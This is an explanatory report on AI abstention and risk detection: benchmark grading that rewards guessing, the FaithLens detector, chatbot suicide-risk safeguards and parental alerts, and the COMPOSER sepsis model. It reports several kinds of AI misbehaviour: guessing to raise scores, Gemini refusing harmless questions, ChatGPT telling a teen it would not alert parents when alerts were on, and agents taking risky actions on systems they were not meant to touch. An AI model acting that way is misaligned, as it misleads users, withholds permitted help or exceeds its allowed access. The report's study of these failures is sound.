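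These results improve on an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, which had no real notion of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under the earlier theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version uses a set of errors instead and allows "I don't know" as a valid output.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way the field grades models discourages this. Suppose two models take a 100-question test and both get the same 60 questions right. On the other 40, a guess has a one in four chance of being right. One model abstains on all 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

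| Points lost per wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

Under plain accuracy (the first row), the guesser wins. In general, if a wrong answer loses $L$ points and an abstention scores 0, a guess with a chance $p$ of being right gains $p - L(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive only if $p > L/(1+L)$, so with a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right raises the average score.

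Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors. They doubt that another specialized hallucination test would change much while the main tests reward guessing. They propose adding the penalty for wrong answers to the existing tests and stating it in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

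The two-answer check lowered the accuracy of all four models, by 10 points for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised every model's score on questions with a stated penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than a program that always abstained.

### Objections to the grading argument

The argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under common grading, but not that this is the main reason models guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Developers can also choose to forgo the points gained by guessing. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 2.6%. OpenAI later released GPT-5-mini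 even though it answered only 16.0% correctly. It answered 20.8% incorrectly and declined 63.2%.

Results from the same two models support the proposal, though. When told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. Roughly one in ten of the guesses it had been withholding were right, and withholding them had lowered its ordinary accuracy score.

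Kalai and colleagues themselves raise two further difficulties. Real users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so a test that announces its penalty is less like normal use than one that does not. Marking each reply as right, wrong or abstained also leaves no place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1998", which is often the most useful answer. Neither difficulty is a reason to score by accuracy alone, but the first is serious because a model could learn to be careful only when a penalty is stated.

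Web search reduces a model's need to guess a birthday, but some birthdays are not published anywhere. When a search fails, a model graded only on accuracy still has a better expected score if it guesses than if it abstains.

### How often leading models abstain

The SimpleQA experiment from February 2026 also gives the rates for the four models in ordinary use, with no search or mention of a penalty. The error and abstention rates below are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so they may be off by a point or two.

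| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |

SimpleQA consists of obscure questions, so error rates in everyday conversation are likely to be lower than these. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, yet the answers it did give were wrong about as often as GPT-5's, so a model can abstain often without reliably picking out the questions it would get wrong.

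All four models date from 2025, and figures for newer ones are harder to find. According to the blog Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured 57% accuracy for GPT-5.5 on its knowledge test AA-Omniscience in April 2026, a record at the time, and a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate must refer to the 43% of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it would have answered somewhat under 40% of all questions wrongly and declined about 5%. This report is second-hand, but it fits the pattern of Gemini 3 Pro, which was also highly accurate and hardly ever declined to answer.

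Models abstain far more often when the prompt offers them a way to do so. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacteria, with a prompt that allowed the reply "NA" for unknown species. Overall, the models correctly declined in 66% of replies and assigned the non-existent species to a group in 33.6%. GPT-5 declined 97.5% of the time and Grok 4 declined 96%, although both had answered nearly everything on SimpleQA. The small model Llama 3.2 3B declined only 8% of the time. An invented name is probably easier to recognise as unknown than a real but obscure fact, so the prompt may account for only part of the difference, but developers can change it easily.

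### Checking an answer against its source

Many systems give the model a document, such as a medical guideline or search results. A detector can then compare the answer with the document, which helps with repeated errors because the evidence comes from outside the model. It can also point to where the two disagree. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector with 8 billion parameters that does both. It receives a document and a claim, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. A claim fails if it contradicts the document, misinterprets it, or can't be verified from it. FaithLens therefore passes a claim that repeats a mistake in the document.

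Si and colleagues first trained the model on examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Each example contained some reasoning, an explanation and a verdict. They kept an example only if its verdict was correct, its explanation made the correct verdict more probable for the model before training, and it helped with a varied set of other cases. The last condition was meant to stop easy examples from crowding out the rest. Of the 52,000 examples, 28,000 remained.

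In a second stage, Si and colleagues trained the detector on new cases, giving it one point each for a correct verdict, the right format and a useful explanation. To test usefulness, they gave the explanation, the document and the claim to an untrained Llama model of the same size. The explanation received its point if that model reached the correct verdict.

FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 score of 86.4 on 12 sets of test cases, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Macro-F1 combines precision and detection rate and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. The 0.3-point lead is too small to mean much, but checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

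Si and colleagues had the explanations judged in two ways. GPT-4.1 rated them for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and gave FaithLens an average of 90.4 out of 100, below GPT-5.2's 94.4 and above GPT-4o's 84.1. The reasoning text that FaithLens writes before its explanation got only 75.5. Human raters then compared its explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 cases:

| | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
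|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

People therefore found the explanations more informative but somewhat harder to read. GPT-4o was a fairly weak baseline, because GPT-4.1 had rated GPT-4o's explanations lower than those of most other large models.

Both judges rated how good an explanation seems to a reader, but neither tested whether it matches what drove the verdict. The training reward comes closer to testing this, since the explanation has to help a second model reach the right answer. However, an explanation that just states the verdict confidently might also pass. GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so its scores don't measure how convincing FaithLens is when it wrongly clears a false claim, which is when a convincing explanation would do the most harm.

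## A chatbot and a user at risk of suicide

A chatbot can answer every question accurately and still do harm if it misses that the person asking is in danger. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents, her closest friend and her therapist did not know how bad her condition was. She had described it to ChatGPT for months, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages that her friend found after her death. In such a case, the hazard is the user's own state, which the system can infer only from what the user types.

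### How a conversation sets off an alarm

Developers train the chatbot's own model to recognise signs of distress and change its reply, for instance by refusing a dangerous request, asking whether the user is safe, or giving the number of a helpline such as 988 in the US. A separate classifier can also read the conversation and compute a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the company's software can do things the model can't do in its reply, such as switching the conversation to another model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI began to route conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently.

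The strongest reaction is to involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that works as follows:

1. The user nominates another adult, who has to accept the invitation within a week.
2. If the automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
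3. Specially trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.
4. If the staff also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with advice on how to check in. The message contains no part of the conversation.

The feature helps only people who set it up beforehand. Chatterjee (2026) warned in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be difficult for someone already in crisis. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, also after a staff review.

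Risk may build up over many messages. A user might mention sleeping badly on Monday, call themselves a burden on Thursday, and ask a week later who could take over their dog. A classifier that scores each message separately may find nothing alarming in any of them. One that reads the whole conversation is more likely to detect the risk, but it also has more material that could trigger false alarms. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that the company's safeguards needed to become more reliable in long conversations and across separate chats, and that content sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated its severity.

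### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. NPR applied the first figure to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week.

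OpenAI also reported how well an update to GPT-5, its default model, handled such conversations. The company and mental health clinicians had written guides to desired and undesired replies, and an automated grader used them to score the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two more tests, in which language models checked replies for content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

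| Share of acceptable replies | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult suicide and self-harm conversations, scored against the guides | 77% | 91% |
| Self-harm intent, no forbidden content | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Requests for self-harm instructions, no forbidden content | 80.5% | 89.0% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It estimated that the share of replies falling short in real traffic had dropped by 65%, but did not publish the share itself. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

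However, two clinicians judging the same reply agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. They would agree 50% of the time if each approved half of all replies at random. An automated score of 91% therefore measures agreement with OpenAI's written standard more than agreement with any particular clinician.

OpenAI later reported higher figures. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, the company said its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These are again the company's own tests, but they cover long conversations, where its safeguards used to weaken.

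### One user in 670

The published prevalence is low enough to make false alarms a serious problem. If a detector caught 95% of the users with explicit signs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the share of correct alarms, or positive predictive value, would be below 3%. Among 900 million users, it would flag about 46 million people a week. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 59% of the alarms would be correct, but there would still be 2.2 million a week, or about 13,000 an hour, too many for a small team to review. A company therefore has to limit human review to users who have signed up for it, to the most alarming conversations, or both. Many more false alarms are acceptable when the only response is to show a helpline number.

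The published prevalence figure of 0.15% also depends on a detector. A false positive rate of 0.1% would by itself make 0.1% of users appear to be at risk, two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't give its false positive rate or the share of real cases it finds. The figure can also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who is in danger but gives no explicit sign.

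### Graded questions to three chatbots

Researchers outside the AI companies cannot see real conversations, so they write their own prompts. McBain and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinical psychologists and psychiatrists rated each question by how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts, and the ratings divided the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, for 9,000 responses (HealthDay, *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*, 2025).

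None of the chatbots directly answered very-high-risk questions about suicide. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*. Euronews (2025) reported that Claude was more likely than ChatGPT to answer directly overall. One of the researchers said in Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) that Gemini mostly declined to answer even low-risk questions.

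Because Gemini is so cautious, a person who asks a harmless question about suicide, perhaps out of worry for a friend, gets no help. The three companies had in effect set different thresholds, and the clinicians' ratings suggest that none of these matched the risk well for questions in the middle of the scale. Each question was asked on its own, so the study provides little evidence about risk that builds up over a conversation. It also predates OpenAI's October update.

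Common Sense Media, a US organisation that assesses media and technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in late 2025. Its *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but that in long conversations they missed scattered hints and their safeguards weakened.

### Testing ChatGPT's teen mode

A larger test followed when OpenAI launched a mode for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers posing as teenagers ran the same 390 mental health prompts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. These 201 covered conditions from depression to eating disorders, but the last two rows of the table show only the prompts about suicide and self-harm.

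| Share of responses to prompts that warranted a resource | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Suicide and self-harm: named a hotline | 88% | 77% |
| Suicide and self-harm: gave any resource | 88% | 88% |

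In both rounds, about one in eight responses on suicide and self-harm offered no resource. Before the new mode launched, nearly every response to the 201 prompts asked a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. When the chatbot asks fewer questions, a detector that works from text has less information to use.

However, clinical reviewers judged much of the advice to be sound, and the rise in referrals to trusted adults is an improvement for children. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not explain every difference. The organization also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other.

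ChatGPT also raised false alarms in the test. The experts thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. A single needless referral does little harm, but a teenager who sees many may stop reading them.

### Alerts that did not reach parents

The testers also created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. In the main test, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch both arrived within an hour. In 2025 Common Sense Media had found that alerts often took more than 24 hours.

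OpenAI disputes the result. It told the testers that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, it also blamed a possible technical delay. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation. The accounts linked for more than three hours count against OpenAI's explanation, but the report does not give their number.

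Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how severe a disclosure is, but the evidence for this is weak. The accounts with alerts may also have been linked for longer, and both alerts after the launch came from paid accounts, while the new accounts were free. One of these alerts dates from 28 August, three days after that round of testing began. The evidence that explicit disclosures can go unreported for an hour is much stronger.

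### Companion-chatbot laws

New York and California both regulate chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.

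California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator has a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online. The chatbot must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. It must always disclose this to known minors, and must remind them and suggest a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

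From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation. The state will publish data from the reports. However, the number of referrals does not show how many users in danger the system missed or how many referrals were unnecessary. A high count could come from a sensitive detector or from one that sends helpline numbers to people asking about ADHD.

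There is little evidence yet of how these laws work in practice. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, but such an investigation can rest on other laws. The California Legislature has gone further with *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law, which the governor approved in September 2026. According to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill requires operators to notify a parent of a credible threat of imminent self-harm and independent auditors to check compliance. Unlike the count of referrals, an audit could measure missed cases.

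The law takes effect in July 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT failed Common Sense Media's tests of three of the law's requirements: crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. Common Sense Media sponsored the law, and OpenAI endorsed it. The institute that ran the tests also receives money from the OpenAI Foundation.

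### Missed cases, false alarms and privacy

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him, the Arizona Daily Star reported. In its court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, the system detected his distress repeatedly, and the dispute is largely about whether another referral is an adequate response when the conversation continues. By October 2026, according to Digital Trends, at least 13 lawsuits alleged harm involving GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. A death that follows long conversations with a chatbot was not necessarily caused by them.

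Stronger reactions would catch more of these cases, but they also carry risks. Before OpenAI notifies anyone, its staff must review a conversation that the user may have thought was private. A mistaken alert can also reveal a secret to the wrong person. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him might have put a real girl in her position in more danger. Users who fear such alerts might stop confiding in the chatbot or hide the signs that a detector needs.

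Users can only weigh this if they know how the system will react. Trusted Contact does well here because ChatGPT tells the user about a possible notification before anyone sends it. But in one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old that it would not contact parents, even though parental notifications were on. The model that writes the reply may have no information about what the separate alert system will do. Parents got little explanation either, since the alerts did not give the time of the conversation. California's Senate Bill 243 does not close this gap, because its disclosure rules require operators to publish their general protocol but not to tell a user which message set off a referral.

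### Agents and their own risky actions

Language models that work as agents, running commands, sending messages or changing files on a user's behalf, also need to recognise danger in what they are about to do. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 11 models could tell from records of agents at work whether the agents had behaved safely. The best, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 74%, and no other model clearly beat guessing. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that models identified dangerous actions more than 98% of the time when asked directly, but avoided them in fewer than 26% of the tests when acting as agents. Newer models may do better, although in several incidents in 2026 agents took harmful actions on real systems that they were not supposed to touch.

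## A sepsis alarm that can decline to answer

Sepsis is organ failure that results from the body's response to an infection. It causes about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Antibiotics and fluids help more the earlier they start, but early signs such as a fast pulse or low blood pressure also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores each patient's risk from the electronic record. Since most patients never develop sepsis, even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms. Staff who get too many false alarms may start to dismiss the correct ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

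COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego, marks patients as indeterminate instead of scoring them if their data differ too much from its training data. For other patients, it can list the measurements that contributed most to the score. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues introduced it in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021). Two emergency departments in San Diego began using it in December 2022.

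### From the record to a score

Every hour, COMPOSER processes 34 vital signs and laboratory values and six background facts, such as age and length of stay. Many of the values are old, because nobody measures everything every hour. The network's first layer therefore multiplies each value by a weight that depends on its age $\delta$ in hours:

$$f(\delta) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha^2 \delta/24}}\right).$$

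A fresh measurement has a weight of 1. If $\alpha = 1$, the weight falls to 0.54 after one day and 0.09 after three. Zero stands for an average value, so a measurement fades towards the average as it ages. Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each measurement.

This layer also makes it harder for the network to rely on how often staff take measurements. Staff test sicker patients more often, so testing frequency predicts sepsis well at one hospital but can mislead the network at another with different routines. An encoder then condenses the patient's data into 40 numbers. The system checks whether these numbers look familiar, and the last part of the network computes the risk of sepsis only if they do.

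### Conformal prediction, step by step

The familiarity check uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that can be added to almost any model. In its standard form it works as follows:

1. Set aside a group of calibration cases, which represent the data the model should be able to handle.
2. Choose a strangeness score, which is higher the less a case resembles the others.
3. Compute the score for the new case and for every calibration case, and count the calibration cases that are at least as strange as the new one.
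4. Add one to the count, for the new case itself, and divide by the total number of cases, again including the new one. With $n$ calibration cases and $a$ for the strangeness score, the result is the p-value:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \ge a_{\text{new}}\} + 1}{n + 1}.$$

5. Reject the new case if $p$ is no higher than a cut-off, such as 0.05.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and a new patient is stranger than 97 of them. The other two are at least as strange, so $p = (2+1)/(99+1) = 0.03$, and the system rejects the patient.

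The method guarantees a limit on unnecessary rejections. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 others, that patient is equally likely to hold any rank in strangeness among the 100. The test rejects the new patient if they rank among the five strangest, so the chance of rejecting a familiar patient is 5%. This holds for any strangeness score, even a useless one. The guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar patients, and a useless score would fail to reject most of them. It also doesn't cover whether the model is right about the patients it accepts.

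The guarantee depends on the assumption that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. A new hospital can break this assumption because it has different patients, laboratories and routines, and so can changes over time at the same hospital. If the purpose is to detect unfamiliar patients, an engineer would want rejections to jump at a new hospital. A broken assumption is more serious when conformal prediction is supposed to limit the model's errors.

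### An error limit tested at other hospitals

In *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used conformal prediction to limit errors. Their model predicts whether an intensive care patient with sepsis will survive. It computes a p-value for each outcome and keeps every outcome whose p-value is above the cut-off. If the p-values are 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death, a cut-off of 0.05 keeps both outcomes, and the system refers the case to a doctor for review. A cut-off of 0.15 leaves only survival. A cut-off of 0.40 leaves neither, which usually means the patient is unlike the training cases.

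They trained and calibrated the model on patients from one Boston hospital, then tested it on other patients from the same hospital and on a database covering many US hospitals. With the cut-off at 0.10, the true outcome should be missing from the answer at most 10% of the time. The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
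| Patients | 4,187 | 10,362 |
| One outcome, correct | 60.2% | 49.6% |
| One outcome, wrong | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Both outcomes, sent for review | 29.4% | 38.6% |
| Wrong among answers with one outcome | 14.8% | 19.2% |

The error rate at the other hospitals was slightly above the guaranteed limit of 10%. The system mostly responded to the change by sending more patients for review. However, the guarantee doesn't limit the number in the last row, which is the one that matters to a doctor who sees a definite prediction. An answer that includes both outcomes can't be wrong, so the more often the system gives one, the more errors it can make among its other answers without exceeding the limit. Of the patients at other hospitals for whom the system predicted only death, 54% survived.

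The system never gave an empty answer at this cut-off, even though 93 of the 103 input features differed significantly between the two databases. This is probably because Yang and colleagues calculated strangeness from the model's predicted probabilities, which measure uncertainty between survival and death, not how unfamiliar a case is.

### COMPOSER's two reference sets

COMPOSER uses a strangeness score that is closer to the feature-based detectors for images. If $h_i$ is the list of 40 numbers for case $i$, the score is

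$$a_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert\,\lVert h_j \rVert}.$$

Each term measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. A patient with an average similarity of 0.9 to 99 others has a strangeness of about −89. A patient with an average similarity of 0.2 is stranger, with a higher score of about −20.

Shashikumar and colleagues built two reference sets from the training data, one containing hours from patients with sepsis and the other hours from patients without it. COMPOSER compares each new case with both sets and computes a risk score if the p-value exceeds 0.05 for at least one of them. Otherwise, it rejects the case as indeterminate. Separate sets let the developers control how often the system rejects cases from each group, which matters because rejecting a patient with sepsis is much more harmful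 than rejecting one without it.

Their p-value is the count divided by the number of reference cases, without the standard step of adding one to each, so the earlier example would give 2/99, or 0.02. The omission makes almost no difference when the sets are large.

How COMPOSER's developers chose the reference cases matters more. They filtered the training cases by how much data was missing and by how badly the model had misjudged them, using the cutoffs that gave the best results with extra weight on detecting sepsis. The reference cases are therefore cleaner and easier than ordinary patients, so even a new patient at the same hospital isn't exchangeable with them. As a result, COMPOSER rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of hours without sepsis in the emergency departments and 24.6% to 27.8% in intensive care, including at the hospital that supplied the training data. The 0.05 in COMPOSER is best understood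 as an adjustable setting, because it doesn't limit unnecessary rejections to 5%.

### The test on 515,720 patients

The 2021 study covered 515,720 patients in the emergency departments and intensive care units of the UC San Diego and Emory University health systems. COMPOSER learned from San Diego patients only. Its AUROC ranged from 0.925 to 0.953 across the six patient groups. Overall, it marked as indeterminate about 20% of the hourly windows from patients without sepsis and about 8% of those from patients with sepsis.

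When the system rejects an hour, it assesses the patient again an hour later with new data. It typically rejected every septic hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis. But the test began two hours after arrival in the emergency department and four hours after arrival in intensive care, and it left out patients who already had sepsis by then.

In intensive care at the second hospital, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, against 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is a little under one false alarm per hour instead of about six. The positive predictive value hardly changed, though, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%.

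These results are hard to reconcile. If 23% of the plain network's alarms were correct and it raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour, it must also have raised about 0.09 correct alarms per patient-hour. But only 3% of the patient-hours at that unit counted as septic. The published measures therefore can't all be based on the same way of counting alarms and hours, which makes the 85% reduction less certain than it looks. The reduction also can't be credited to abstention alone, because the plain network lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements too.

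Some false alarms were still useful, since about half were for patients who had another serious problem within 72 hours, such as an infection without organ failure or the need for a ventilator.

Shashikumar and colleagues admitted that it was not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggested separating out cases with a lot of missing data, so that the system could recommend more laboratory tests. They also proposed tracking the monthly share of indeterminate cases to tell when the model needs retraining.

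### What the nurses saw

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in use. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient whose score was above the threshold, an alert warned that the patient was at risk of severe sepsis and listed the model's top reasons. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. After the nurse answered, the alert stayed silent for 8 or 12 hours.

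The alert went to nurses because they open charts more often than emergency doctors, who may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. There were about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses promised to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases and closed 5.9% of alerts without an answer. In earlier tests, about one in five alerts at this threshold had been correct, so the low number of alerts per nurse probably did more than accuracy to prevent alarm fatigue.

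Only a high score triggered the alert. The system sent no message for indeterminate or low-risk patients, so the two groups apparently looked the same to a nurse. If so, abstaining filtered out false alarms, but the system didn't notify anyone when it was unable to judge.

### Fewer deaths than expected

The before-and-after study included 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the alert and 1,152 from the five months after it. In the second period, 9.5% of patients died in hospital. The expected rate without the alert, estimated with a statistical model, was 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The difference corresponds to 22 deaths. After the alert was introduced, 53.4% of patients received all the recommended tests and treatments, against an expected 48.4%.

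The estimate of 22 lives saved depends heavily on the forecast. Actual mortality fell from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% after it, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The remaining 1.1 points of the estimated benefit come from a rise that the model predicted but nobody observed. By a rough calculation, the actual drop could easily be chance in groups of this size, so without the forecast there is little reason to believe the estimate. It was reasonable to expect a rise, though, because the second period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter.

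Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites. EMS1, a news site for emergency medical services, identifies it as the medical center in Hillcrest and the other as Jacobs Medical Center in La Jolla. The Hillcrest hospital serves many patients with limited access to care and may have had more room for improvement, but the study can't confirm this.

The alert could also have changed who counted as a sepsis patient. The study's definition requires a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert may lead doctors to order these for milder cases. Average mortality would then fall even if nobody's treatment improved. The number of sepsis patients rose from about 7.2 to 7.9 a day, though the season could also explain this. But patients in both periods had nearly the same organ function and blood results when sepsis began, which is evidence against a large shift towards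 milder cases.

Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to notify a doctor. For a typical 80-year-old man, the estimated time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The alert might save lives by speeding up treatment, but nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who most obviously needed antibiotics, who might have received them early anyway.

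Boussina and colleagues did not randomise patients or staff, and both departments used the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. They acknowledge that the study therefore can't establish cause and effect. UC San Diego was less careful in its press release, *Study*, writing that the algorithm had "resulted in" a 17% reduction in mortality.

Even if the whole reduction was real, the study could not show which part of the system caused it. The hospital introduced the alarm, the abstention and the displayed reasons together, after six months of preparation that included training sessions for nurses. The reasons may have helped nurses decide which alerts to pass on, or the alert may have worked just as well without them. To find out, a hospital would have to randomise nurses or shifts to alerts with and without each feature. The study also did not measure harm to patients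 without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

### The Epic model and alarm fatigue

Most US hospitals that use a sepsis model buy one, often from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, much lower than Epic had reported. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model triggered alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. It identified only 7% of the sepsis patients whom a clinician had missed, the patients for whom an alarm is most useful.

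The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when sepsis began. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

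Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two across 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The ranges show the lowest and highest results among the four systems.

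| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC per visit | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Positive predictive value per visit, at 60% detection | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 is clearly better, but its alerts remain a burden. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If a score passes the threshold on Monday and the patient develops sepsis on Thursday, a count per visit treats this as one correct alarm, even though a nurse who checks the patient on Monday finds nothing. Wong and colleagues also counted every score above the threshold, treating it as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that count, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeats for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones accurate.

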